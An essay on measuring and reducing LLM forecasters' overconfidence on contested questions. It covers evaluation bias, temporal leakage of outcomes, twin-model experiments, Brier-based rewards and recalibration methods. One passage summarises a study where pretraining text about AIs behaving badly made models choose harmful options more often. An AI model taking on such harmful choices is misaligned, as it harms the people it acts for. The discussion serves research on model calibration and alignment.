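Testing models only on questions that commentators got confidently wrong can't show whether the models inherited the commentators' confidence. Every sensible forecaster looks overconfident on such questions, including one whose probabilities are exactly right.

Suppose commentators give their favored outcome a 90% chance on each of 1,000 questions, and it happens on 750 of them. A forecaster who says 75% every time is perfectly calibrated. But on the 250 surprise questions, where the outcome contradicted the commentary, that forecaster was on the wrong side of 50% every time. The table gives Brier scores (lower is better) for four forecasters who each stick to one probability for the commentators' favorite:

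| Probability given to the commentators' favorite | 250 surprises only | All 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, copying the commentators | 0.81 | 0.21 |
| 75%, calibrated | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10%, contradicting the commentators | 0.01 | 0.61 |

The forecaster who always contradicts the commentators is nearly perfect on the surprises and by far the worst overall.

Testing forecasts only on surprising outcomes can make a bad forecast look better than a good one, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared an ideal forecast with a deliberately bad one that was always 2.5 units higher. Over all the outcomes, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the ideal forecast and 6.96 for the bad one. On roughly the highest 5% of outcomes, the bad forecast had the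 lower error, 1.61 against 2.12. Grouping cases by what the forecaster said, rather than by what happened, avoids this problem. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, uses supermarket sales to explain why. Nobody forecasts negative sales, so every item that sold nothing had a forecast that was too high, however good the forecasting system.

Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok search the web and forecast all 104 World Cup matches about a day before kickoff. Over the whole tournament, the models were underconfident. The result each model rated most likely happened more often than it had forecast, by about 7 percentage points for Gemini and 12 for Claude. All four models got eight matches wrong, including Norway's win over Brazil, and in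 each of these they had picked the favorite. Someone who saw only those eight matches would conclude that the models were too confident in favorites.

The eight matches seem to come from the knockout rounds alone. The models disagreed about the most likely result in only eight of the 104 matches, and each was wrong at least 33 times, so all four were wrong together at least 25 times. Adding the other misses wouldn't help, because the sample would still leave out the models' correct forecasts. The underconfidence may be partly luck, since favorites did better in this tournament than the betting odds implied. Favorites whose odds implied about a 62% chance won 78% of the time.

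### Choosing questions by the commentary

In a sound test, researchers select questions by how confident commentators were beforehand and keep all of them, whatever the outcome. For each question, they record the probability the model gives to the outcome commentators favored. They then compare the average probability with the share of those outcomes that happened. If 75% happened, an average of 85% would mean the model was ten points too confident, 75% would show no gap, and 65% would mean it was too cautious. The geofence case *Chatrie* could be included on the basis of press reports after oral argument, but researchers would have to keep it even if the Court had ruled the other way.

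A ten-point gap wouldn't show what caused the excess confidence, so the test also needs equally hard questions that commentators hedged on or didn't discuss.

A gap can also arise because the model has less information than the commentators. Suppose a model knows nothing about these disputes and gives every favorite a 60% chance, which is how often favorites win in general. It will look too cautious on questions where commentators had good reason to be confident. Checking the model's calibration on a broader set of questions would reveal this.

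The questions should come from a list written before the outcomes were known. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes problems with questions written afterwards from news reports. News covers what happened more than what didn't, and the questions become absurdly specific. One dataset includes a question about whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street.

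Both possible answers must also be checkable by the time of the test. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A test run in 2025 can include the question only if the answer is "no", because a "yes" could not have been confirmed until 2026, when she would have turned 100. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset had settled early in this way.

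The Kalshi test's sampling method is a reasonable one to copy. Nel took at most two questions from each series of recurring markets, kept those that closed after every model's training cutoff, and drew 300 at random. But 28% of the questions were about sports, and nobody recorded what commentators had said about any of them.

### Scoring the commentary

To score commentary, coders who don't know the outcome assign numbers to text written before it. Swamy and colleagues scored tweets about elections, awards and sports by paying online workers to rate whether each writer believed a contender would win, on a five-point scale from "Definitely Yes" to "Definitely No". The workers separately rated whether the writer *wanted* that contender to win. Coders should also separate predictions from preferences in opinion columns, because a law professor who writes that the Court should strike down a rule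 hasn't predicted that it will.

Seven people rated each of the 3,543 tweets for a total of about $1,000, so hand-coding is affordable for a few hundred questions. Automatic coding is cheaper but less reliable. At the setting Swamy and colleagues used, about 80% of the tweets their program labeled as predicting a win did so, but it found only 44% of the tweets that predicted one. The program also did much worse on tweets about India's elections when it was trained without any, so a new subject needs its own hand-coded sample.

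Their program also combined "definitely" and "probably" into one category, which discards the information this test needs most. Two newer tools preserve such differences. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) describes a small model that converts a hedged sentence into a confidence score. Earlier researchers had checked such conversions against a human survey that covers only 18 expressions, such as "highly likely". *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) gives each hedging phrase a spread of probabilities instead of a single figure, which suits a vague word like "likely". But those spreads come from language models' judgments. If the tested model misinterprets hedges in the same way, the error will be hard to detect, so human ratings are safer.

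Researchers then have to combine many writers into a score for each question. Suppose there are 20 articles about a pending ruling:

| What the articles say | Number | Coded probability of reversal |
|---|---|---|
| The Court will reverse | 14 | 95% |
| The Court will probably reverse | 4 | 70% |
| The Court won't reverse | 2 | 5% |

The average is 81%. Twenty articles that each gave reversal an 81% chance would have the same average but be much more cautious, so it helps to also record the share of writers who expect reversal (90%) and how sure those writers are on average (89%). *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) uses a similar approach for online arguments about moral dilemmas, combining the linguistic signs of certainty separately for each side.

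Researchers should also calculate the score both with and without duplicate texts. Swamy and colleagues removed near-duplicate tweets, which makes sense for measuring opinion, but a model may learn more from a column that fifty sites republish.

Collecting old commentary can itself introduce hindsight. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, they prominently saw pages about the city's Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only during the pandemic. Another search returned a page dated January 2024 that mentioned a Nobel Prize announced that October. Someone who gathers columns with a current search engine will tend to find those that later events made interesting. A newspaper archive with fixed dates avoids most of this problem.

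Researchers should also use the commentary score to decide which outcomes count as surprises, because journalists may call a result shocking only once they know it. Swamy and colleagues' program used tweets written before the 2016 Oscars to give *The Revenant* a score of 0.73 for best film, so its loss was a surprise by that measure.

### Adding a market price

Commentators are sometimes confident because the evidence is strong, so a model that agrees with them may just be right. A prediction market's price at the time of the forecast gives a rough measure of the evidence. Researchers can then estimate how closely the model follows each, using log-odds:

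$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c} + d\,\ln\frac{m}{1-m} + \text{error}$$

Here $p$ is the model's probability of "yes", $c$ is the commentary score and $m$ is the market price. The constant $a$ is the model's general lean towards "yes" or "no". A value of $d$ above 1 means the model's forecasts are generally more extreme than the market's. The commentary coefficient $b$ measures how far the model moves with the commentators when the price stays the same. Log-odds are infinite at 0% and 100%, so any score at either value needs a small adjustment first.

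With a price of 75% and commentary at 90%, two quite different models would both forecast 85%:

| Model | Market 75%, commentary 90% | Market 75%, commentary 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Follows commentary ($b = 0.3$, $d = 1$) | 85% | 75% |
| Exaggerates everything ($b = 0$, $d = 1.6$) | 85% | 85% |

Only the questions on which commentators were divided separate the two.

A positive $b$ alone isn't evidence of a fault, because commentators may know things the market price doesn't reflect, especially when few people are trading. Researchers can check by running a similar regression with the actual outcomes in place of the model's forecasts. If commentary helps predict outcomes beyond what the price predicts, with a coefficient of about 0.3, the model is giving it the right weight. If commentary adds no predictive value but still shifts the model's forecasts, the model gives it too much weight.

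The model could also have reached the commentators' conclusion independently, from the same facts. To test this, researchers can calculate separate scores for columns published before and after the model's training ended, since a model without search can't have learned from the later ones. If the forecasts follow the later columns as closely as the earlier ones, shared reasoning is a better explanation than absorption.

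The coefficient can also be too low. If traders read the same columns and move the price, holding the price constant hides part of the commentators' influence. And if a model learned a confident tone from commentary in general, it would be overconfident on every question, which would raise $d$ and leave $b$ at zero. The regression can therefore detect the effect of commentary on particular disputes, but not the effect of commentary as a whole.

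It also assumes that the model hasn't seen the price. In the World Cup study, the models' probabilities correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 with those implied by the betting odds, and no model had a better Brier score than the odds. Ding and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly restating the price. Turning off search doesn't fully solve this, because old prices can be in the training data. Paleka and colleagues mention a question about AI at the International Math Olympiad that people had been betting on since May 2023. A market that opened after the model's training cutoff avoids the problem.

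### Keeping the outcomes out

Leakage does particular damage here because it hides overconfidence. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, describe a leaked forecast as a blend of the honest forecast and the outcome $y$, with a weight $w$ on the outcome:

$$p = (1-w)\,p_{\text{honest}} + w\,y$$

Suppose a model would honestly give 85% to favorites that win 75% of the time. With $w = 0.3$, its forecasts rise to 89.5% when the favorite wins and fall to 59.5% when it loses. They average 82%, so the gap between the average forecast and the actual win rate shrinks from 10 points to 7. Most of the improvement comes from the surprises, where the honest forecast was furthest from the outcome.

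Zhang and Stadie confirmed this pattern by deliberately leaking outcomes into training data. They trained two copies of a base model on the same news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions, but removed the outcomes from one copy's documents. Among questions whose outcomes appeared in 64 documents, the leak improved the Brier score by 0.010 on the easiest fifth and by 0.128 on the hardest fifth.

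Researchers usually check for leakage by testing whether a model does better on questions that settled before its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie show that this check is unreliable. They tested five leading models only on questions that settled after their cutoffs, so none could have learned the answers in training. Four still did significantly better on the ones that settled earlier, probably because a model's general knowledge becomes outdated.

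The simplest way to avoid testing a model on outcomes it has already seen is to use questions that settled well after its training cutoff. Stated cutoffs are approximate. Paleka and colleagues told a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 that its cutoff was November, and it then gave November 15 as the date of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi. It might have guessed, since the press was already discussing a November meeting in October. They suggest leaving a gap of a few months, or using only questions that settled after the model's release.

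A test of absorption also needs commentary that appeared before the training cutoff, because a model without search can't have learned from anything later. That rules out most market questions, which open and close within weeks. Court cases that take a year, elections with long campaigns and old mathematical conjectures are better candidates.

Researchers can't make more questions available for testing by telling a model to ignore what it knows. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models more than 470 questions from Metaculus, some settled before all the models' cutoffs and others after. The models were much more accurate on the earlier questions, though human forecasters had found the two groups about equally hard. Telling the models to use only knowledge from before 2023 removed 48% of the difference in accuracy. It removed 91% on business questions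 but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, where confident commentary is most common.

The models' written reasoning rarely revealed the problem. More than 98% of it didn't mention later events, yet the forecasts were still too good. In one of the blatant exceptions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether any country would join NATO in 2023. It listed the parliaments that had ratified a new member and gave a probability of 100%. Some of the remaining advantage may come from general knowledge of 2023 and 2024 rather than memory of the outcomes, but the instruction should have excluded that knowledge too.

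*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) proposes a stricter method that splits a model's explanation into separate claims and checks when each became known. Its system bases the forecast only on claims that pass this check. This should catch cases like the NATO answer, but it may not remove knowledge that affects a probability without appearing in the explanation.

Another solution is to train models only on text from before a certain date. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a family of models with yearly cutoffs, and checks the cutoffs by measuring how well each model predicts text from different years. The model with a 2020 cutoff got steadily worse at predicting later text, as it should. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, built chat models whose post-training data also predates the cutoff. Existing families cover every year from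 2000 to 2024, according to *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), which describes a model with a much earlier cutoff. Researchers could ask such models about decades of past elections and court cases without waiting for new ones.

It is hard to keep later text out of the training data, even when the source documents are very old. *A Language Model from 1913* mentions a model trained on London documents from 1800 to 1875 that still writes "Digitized by Google". Date-limited models are also small. The largest in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) has 4 billion parameters and performs nearly as well as Gemma-3-4B and LLaMA-7B, which are far behind today's leading models. A small model may be overconfident for reasons that don't apply to a large one.

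Comparing models whose training cutoffs are a year apart would show how the extra year of text changes a forecast, but not whether the commentators' confidence caused the change, because that text adds facts as well as opinions.

### Training twin models

To isolate that confidence, researchers would have to train two models on the same facts and predictions and vary only how certain the writers sound. They could do it in six steps:

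1. Choose several hundred questions that settled after a base model's cutoff. Set some of them aside, and include no text about those in the new training data.
2. For each remaining question, write articles in two versions. Both report the same facts and predict the same outcome, but one says flatly that it will happen and the other says that it has about a 75% chance.
3. Continue training two copies of the base model with identical settings, one on the confident articles and one on the hedged ones.
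4. Ask both models for probabilities on all the questions. Measure how likely each is to answer "yes" as well as the percentage it states.
5. Give both models the same post-training and ask again.
6. Repeat the questions with no articles in the prompt, with a plain list of facts, with the confident articles and with the hedged ones.

A language model could do the rewriting in the second step. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* includes a prompt for matching a text's tone to chosen hedging words while keeping its meaning. People would still have to check that no facts had changed. The last step resembles the Ukraine study's comparison of information conditions, but it separates tone from facts. It should use the experiment's own articles, because real search results can differ in more than tone. When Karkar and Chopra added news to a question about applications to an academic program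 called MATS, the articles were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, and the model answered about that instead.

The closest precedent is *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which tested how models behave rather than how sure they are. Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only what the text said about AI systems, then gave them scenarios with a good and a harmful option. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the harmful option 45% of the time. When about 1% of the training text consisted of invented documents about AIs behaving well, the figure fell to 9%. With documents about AIs behaving badly, it rose to 51%. Even a small amount of pretraining text about a subject can therefore change a model's answers.

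Three of their results affect the design of a twin experiment. The documents about bad behavior had no effect on scenarios drawn from sources that the invented documents didn't cover, while those about good behavior did, so the experiment needs some questions that no articles cover. After post-training, the model that had read about bad behavior chose harmful actions less often than the ordinary one, so testing at only one stage could be misleading. Measured after post-training, adding the documents only in the last 1% of training worked almost as well as including them throughout. Training each model from scratch took about 20,000 hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips, so starting from an existing base model would save most of the computing time.

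Tice and colleagues could afford only one training run per condition, so chance in training may have caused some of the differences. Zhang and Stadie dealt with a similar problem by randomly varying the number of documents per question within the same model. A twin experiment could likewise give one model confident articles on a random half of the questions and hedged articles on the rest, and give the other model the reverse. Any general difference between the two models would then cancel out. A general change in tone would cancel out too, so the experiment would also need the original pair.

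The table shows what each view predicts for questions on which the outcome commentators expected happens 75% of the time. The figures are invented, and the first figure in each pair is for the model trained on confident articles.

| View | Before post-training | After post-training | Effect of confident rather than hedged articles in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models absorb commentators' confidence | 85% / 75% | 85% / 75% | Probably raises both |
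| Confidence is a general habit | 75% / 75% | 85% / 85% | None |
| Models are too cautious | 75% / 75% | 65% / 65% | None, or too small an increase |
| Absorption and habit together | 85% / 75% | 93% / 85% | Probably raises both |

The difference between the two models in each pair measures how much overconfidence was absorbed from the commentary. Any error they share has another cause. The third row assumes that post-training causes the caution. If the caution instead comes from averaging writers who disagree, both models should be too cautious even before post-training. A difference between the models on the questions without articles would mean that they had learned a tone and applied it to new subjects.

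Putting articles in the prompt is a weaker test of the first view, because a model could ignore tone in its prompt but still have absorbed it in training, or the reverse. The experiment would also expose the models to far more commentary on each question than most real disputes receive. A positive result would show that absorption can happen, and varying the number of articles would help determine whether it happens at realistic levels.

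### How many questions a test needs

Zhang and Stadie use a common rule for sample sizes, that a study can reliably detect an effect about 2.8 times its standard error. This gives it an 80% chance of finding a real effect at the usual 5% significance level. If favorites come true 75% of the time, the standard error of the observed share over $n$ independent questions is $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25 / n}$. Detecting a ten-point gap therefore requires

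$$n = \frac{2.8^2 \times 0.75 \times 0.25}{0.10^2} \approx 147$$

This is enough to show that a model is overconfident on questions with confident commentary. Showing that the gap is ten points larger than on equally hard questions with hedged commentary takes about 294 questions in each group, 588 in total, because chance affects both groups.

These figures assume that the questions are independent, but one national swing can decide a dozen Senate races. If questions come in groups of five and outcomes have a correlation of 0.25 within each group, the study needs twice as many questions. The regression also needs more questions because commentators and markets usually agree. If their log-odds have a correlation of 0.9, estimating $b$ with the same precision takes about five times as many questions as it would if they were uncorrelated.

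Even if commentators were confident about every argued case, it would take almost three Supreme Court terms to collect 147 cases, and at least ten terms to collect enough to compare the groups. A study of this size therefore has to combine several fields or use date-limited models on older cases.

The twin experiment needs far fewer questions to detect absorption, because both models answer the same ones and the outcomes cancel out when their forecasts are compared. If the difference between their forecasts varies across questions with a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting an average difference of ten points takes $(2.8 \times 20 / 10)^2$, or about 32 questions. Showing which model is better calibrated would still take a few hundred outcomes, and ruling out chance differences in training would take several pairs of models.

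## What reduces overconfidence on contested questions

If confident commentary makes models overconfident, the most direct remedy is to change the commentary or how models learn from it. Developers can also reward doubt in later training or correct the model's probabilities afterwards, and users can change what the model sees when they ask. Several of these remedies clearly reduce overconfidence on test questions. It is less clear that they would work if commentary were the cause, because no study appears to have compared disputes that attracted confident commentary with disputes that didn't.

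### Changing the training text

Removing commentary at random may do little to reduce overconfidence. If 90 of 100 columns about a pending case predict the same outcome and developers randomly delete half, about 45 of the remaining 50 will still predict it, so the best-fitting probability stays at about 90%. The model might learn the claim less firmly from fewer examples, but to change the balance, developers would have to give more weight to writers with good forecasting records or add reports of how similar disputes ended.

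Rewriting lowers the stated certainty directly, by changing "will" to "will probably", but deciding how much doubt to add is hard. Softening every prediction to 75% would also weaken those that warranted 95%, such as the predictions that President Trump's birthright citizenship order would be struck down.

Developers label a document by putting its web address in front of the unchanged text, so that the model can learn what opinion columns tend to predict separately from what news reports later announce. Research on labels has mostly aimed to make training more efficient. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that a model trained with web addresses needed 60 billion tokens (word fragments) to match one trained on 100 billion without them. Labels for topic or quality did not reduce the number of tokens needed. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) found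 topic labels about as useful as addresses, and suggests that a model may learn to prioritize documents from useful sources. *Beyond URLs* (2025) extends this work to more kinds of labels, also to improve efficiency.

A source can help a model predict text without being right. If hundreds of other pages quote a famous pundit, the pundit's column is very helpful for predicting text, even if the pundit is wrong about the case. In the experiment with made-up aliases, Krasheninnikov and colleagues also found a risk in trusting labels. When one source had usually been reliable, the model absorbed that source's false statements more readily than the other source's true ones. Labels could therefore make a model more likely to absorb a good newspaper's mistakes. The effect of source labels first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters and was stronger in larger ones, so it may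 matter more in today's leading models.

Fan, Paparas and colleagues at Google (2026) ran the closest study of how the choice of training text affects confidence. In *The Magic Correlations*, they trained models on nine mixtures of web pages, code and reference material. In one comparison they replaced general web pages with pages filtered for educational value, then tested whether the models could tell if one sentence follows from another. The correlation between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.68 to −0.12 in a model with 240 million parameters, but rose by 0.16 in a model with a billion parameters.

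Fan and colleagues use this correlation as a sign of calibration, but it compares average confidence with average accuracy across benchmarks, so a model that was 30 points too confident on every benchmark would have a perfect correlation. This category contains only four benchmarks, so one odd result could explain the reversal. Fan and colleagues advise developers who want calibrated models to choose better pretraining data instead of correcting the model later. Their results weaken that advice, because the effect of a mixture on confidence persisted much less through later training in the larger model.

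None of these studies measured calibration on disputed questions, and nobody appears to have rewritten commentary and then tested a model's forecasts. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) tested models' confidence in climate findings but left experiments that remove training data for future work.

### Rewarding stated doubt

Right-or-wrong rewards give a model no reason to admit doubt, because they ignore the confidence it states. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty based on the Brier score. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the confidence the model states, the reward is

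$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

The table shows the average reward when one answer has a 70% chance of being right and the other has 30%:

| Answer given | Stated confidence | Right-or-wrong reward | Reward with the Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelier answer | 100% | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Likelier answer | 95% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Likelier answer | 70% | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Likelier answer | 50% | 0.70 | 0.45 |
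| Other answer | 30% | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The model now does best by giving the more likely answer and stating its true chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove that this holds in general, as long as the penalty has an upper limit. The logarithmic penalty used in pretraining has no upper limit, so an answer with a 50% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 50% would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The model could do better by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence, which earns 0.

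Damani and colleagues tested the reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a small base model. They trained the model on 20,000 questions that each require facts from two paragraphs, after removing one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples. They then tested it on similar questions and on six unfamiliar sets, including trivia, science and math.

| Model | Accuracy, similar questions | ECE, similar questions | ECE, unfamiliar sets |
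|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Reward with the Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

An expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37 is what a model with 63% accuracy would get by claiming to be certain every time. The Brier penalty almost eliminated calibration error on questions similar to those in training, with little loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar question sets, the gap between confidence and accuracy was still about 21 points, so a model trained this way on one kind of question can remain badly calibrated on another.

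All these questions had settled answers. If training includes no disputes on which commentators were confidently wrong, the reward never penalizes a model for relying on them. A model that has learned to lower its confidence when a paragraph is missing may still express certainty when every columnist agrees.

Two other methods teach a model to report how much its own answers vary. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, took a model's repeated answers, added hedges that matched how much they varied, and trained the model on the hedged answers. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, turned this variation into a calibrated score and rewarded the model for stating it. These methods help when a model answers "yes" in 30 of 50 attempts but sounds certain each time. They would help much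 less if commentary had led the model to answer "yes" all 50 times, because its answers would not vary.

### Training on resolved forecasting questions

Unlike trivia questions, real forecasting questions have outcomes. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 Polymarket questions and, in some runs, another 100,000 generated by software. The model read news headlines from before the forecast date, gave a probability and received a reward equal to the negative Brier score. It saw the questions in chronological order, and only once each because a second pass would have let it memorize the outcomes.

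The standard training algorithm partly undid the benefit of the Brier reward. For each question, the algorithm samples several forecasts, compares their rewards with the group's average and divides the differences by how widely the rewards vary. Suppose an event has a 92% chance of happening, and the model tries forecasts of 90% and 100%. The 100% forecast scores 0.01 better if the event happens and 0.19 worse if it doesn't, so the 90% forecast is better on average (0.08 × 0.19 is more than 0.92 × 0.01). But the division makes both differences the same size, which in effect turns the Brier reward back into a right-or-wrong reward, and training then favors 100% in 92% of cases and 90% in only 8%.

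With the standard algorithm, 39.3% of the forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. For example, the model gave a 0% chance that Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times in a press appearance with the French president. Without the division, the share of extreme forecasts fell to 7.9%.

On 1,265 later questions, training with the corrected algorithm reduced the model's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.089 to 0.054. Training with a different algorithm reduced it to 0.062 when Turtel and colleagues averaged the forecasts over seven runs. The market's ECE was 0.043. Brier scores improved from 0.215 to about 0.19, but the market's score was still much better, at 0.151.

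This kind of training comes closest to showing a model how often commentators have been right. If headlines often confidently predict events that never happen, a model earns more reward by discounting them than by following them. But most Polymarket questions aren't famous disputes, so a model could learn to trust headlines a little less in general without learning which subjects attract the worst predictions.

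Later projects have extended the method. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) improved the Brier score of Qwen3-32B by 27% and halved its calibration error. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a 120-billion-parameter model that other researchers trained on about 10,000 resolved questions. In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), a model also learned to run its own searches, which improved calibration by 30% to 40%. Its lead over four larger models was widest on questions on which the betting crowd was undecided, which are the closest to contested questions. But its overall Brier score of 0.254 was only slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256, and slightly worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by forecasting 50% every time.

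The improvement doesn't always carry over to new questions. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, tested the *Future-as-Label* model on 3,208 questions from Kalshi. Its ECE was 0.159, worse than the 0.097 of the same model without the forecasting training. OpenForecaster-8B, a smaller model that other researchers had trained on a mix of real and generated questions, did have a lower ECE after training, 0.093 compared with 0.116 before.

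Leakage is a danger during training as well as testing. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, warns that resolved questions may already be in the pretraining data, and that rewarding a single outcome can teach a model to rationalize it. A model that has memorized how a case ended gets the highest reward by giving that outcome a probability of 99%. If this happens often, the model learns to give extreme probabilities, and it may then do the same for cases it hasn't memorized.

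### Correcting the probabilities afterwards

Recalibration adjusts a model's forecasts without changing the model. Besides the log-odds adjustment that Bridgewater used, the two standard methods are Platt scaling and isotonic regression. Platt scaling fits a smooth curve with two parameters that converts each original forecast into a new one. Isotonic regression instead fits a step function, which can have many steps but never decreases. Both give the same correction to every forecast of 90%, whatever the question is about.

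The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator that Dai and colleagues developed can treat questions differently, because it reads them:

1. A large model such as Claude gives a probability.
2. A Llama model with only a billion parameters reads the question and that probability.
3. It produces a curve showing how plausible each possible probability is. The curve's average is the corrected forecast, and its width shows how unsure the calibrator is.

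Dai and colleagues trained the calibrator on 7,824 resolved questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, using both the outcomes and the human forecasts. Outcomes alone can't determine how wide the curve should be, because a narrow curve and a wide one that both average 60% predict the same share of "yes" outcomes. The width has to come from the spread of the human forecasts.

The table shows ECE on later questions from the same two platforms, and on the new Kalshi questions:

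| Correction | Claude Sonnet 4, same platforms | Qwen3-32B, same platforms | Qwen3-32B, Kalshi |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.104 | 0.111 | 0.097 |
| Platt scaling | 0.034 | 0.079 | 0.148 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.038 | 0.040 | 0.141 |
| Beta-Bernoulli calibrator | 0.027 | 0.046 | 0.059 |

On the two platforms used for training, the new calibrator was only slightly better than the standard methods for Claude, and no better than isotonic regression for Qwen. Its advantage was larger on Kalshi, where the standard methods made calibration worse. Those methods had probably learned how often questions on the first two platforms resolve "yes", and that rate may be quite different on Kalshi.

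The calibrator seems to depend heavily on such rates. Dai and colleagues trained a version that was given only the question, without a forecast. Its Brier score was 0.140, slightly better than the 0.146 for Claude's uncorrected forecasts. But it was worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones, with an AUC of 0.65 against Claude's 0.72. The AUC is the chance that an event that happened got a higher forecast than one that didn't, and guessing gives 0.5.

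If commentary causes the overconfidence, a single correction for all questions can leave some forecasts too high and make others too low. Suppose a model gives each of 500 outcomes a 90% probability. Confident commentary misled the model on 100 of them, and only 70% of those happen. Of the other 400, 90% happen. In total, 430 of the 500 happen, so a global correction lowers every forecast to 86%.

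| Correction | Disputes with confident commentary | Other questions | Overall ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | 0.04 | 0.122 |
| One for all questions | 86% | 86% | 0.00 | 0.120 |
| One for each group | 70% | 90% | 0.00 | 0.114 |

After the global correction, the model is still 16 points overconfident on contested questions and has become 4 points underconfident on everything else. These errors cancel out, so the overall ECE is perfect. Anyone who checked only that figure would conclude that the problem had gone away.

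Separate corrections help slightly in practice. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, combined model forecasts with those of markets, crowds and statistical methods on 4,974 questions. Using different weights for each source, rather than one set for all, lowered the Brier score from 0.0743 to 0.0732. They grouped questions by the source of the competing forecast. Researchers could instead group them by how confident the commentary was, using the scores that a test of absorption would need anyway.

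The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator might learn such a distinction from the wording of the questions, but Dai and colleagues didn't test this. If human forecasters share the commentators' certainty about a dispute, training the calibrator to match their forecasts would restore that certainty. This was probably not a serious problem overall, because the human forecasts in the training data were quite accurate, but forecasters who are accurate overall can still be wrong about the most heavily discussed cases.

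### Changing what the model sees

Before showing a chatbot any news, a user can ask it how often similar events have happened. This would have been useful for the small models whose average forecast rose to nearly 50% after they read articles, since only 15% of the events occurred. The base rate might also counteract confidence learned in pretraining, if the model gives it enough weight.

The evidence for this advice is indirect. In *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026) had 13 models read American companies' quarterly reports and predict which shares would do best. Adding figures that ranked each company against others improved the predictions slightly, but adding a summary of analysts' expectations did not. So comparisons with similar cases were more useful than professional opinion, though the models were ranking shares rather than giving probabilities.

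Getting a model's forecast before showing it anyone else's also helps. Tiwari and colleagues measured how much a model's forecast could improve an existing one from a market or crowd. When the model saw the market or crowd forecast first, the potential reduction in the Brier score fell by about half, from 0.00153 to 0.00072, apparently because the model moved towards the number it was shown.

Another common suggestion is to have the model imagine that the consensus failed and explain why. This could draw attention to neglected possibilities, but the model may not know which ones matter. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) asked models in advance which factual questions their forecasts would depend on. The researchers then generated many forecasts of each event and compared them to find the points on which they differed. The predicted points matched the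 real ones less often than a random shuffle would have. For example, before a college basketball game between Iowa State and Kentucky, a model named free throws as a possible deciding factor, but its forecasts differed over things like how many turnovers Iowa State had forced in an earlier game.

Reber and colleagues conclude that one has to compare many forecasts. But comparing them would miss an assumption that every forecast shares. For example, if commentary has led a model to assume that a court will split along party lines, all its forecasts may start from there. A prompt that specifically questions the consensus might do better, but this study didn't test one.

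Supplying sources that disagree may help counter one-sided commentary. In the Ukraine study, adding Ukrainian sources slightly reduced the models' lean. But a model can also read conflicting sources and ignore the conflict. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) gave three models conflicting web pages on 100 debatable questions, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design. They measured the share of claims in the answers that some pages supported and others contradicted. For GPT-5.4-Mini, the share was 51.3%. Prompts that asked for balance hardly changed it, and the strongest lowered it only to 50.2%. The strongest prompt made Qwen3-32B worse, raising its share from 53.9% to 55.8%.

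Telling a model which of its claims are in dispute may work better than making a general request. When Liu and colleagues did this, the model's answers to questions about common misconceptions became more truthful. However, none of this work measured probabilities, and a model could describe both sides fairly and still give one of them a 95% chance of being right.

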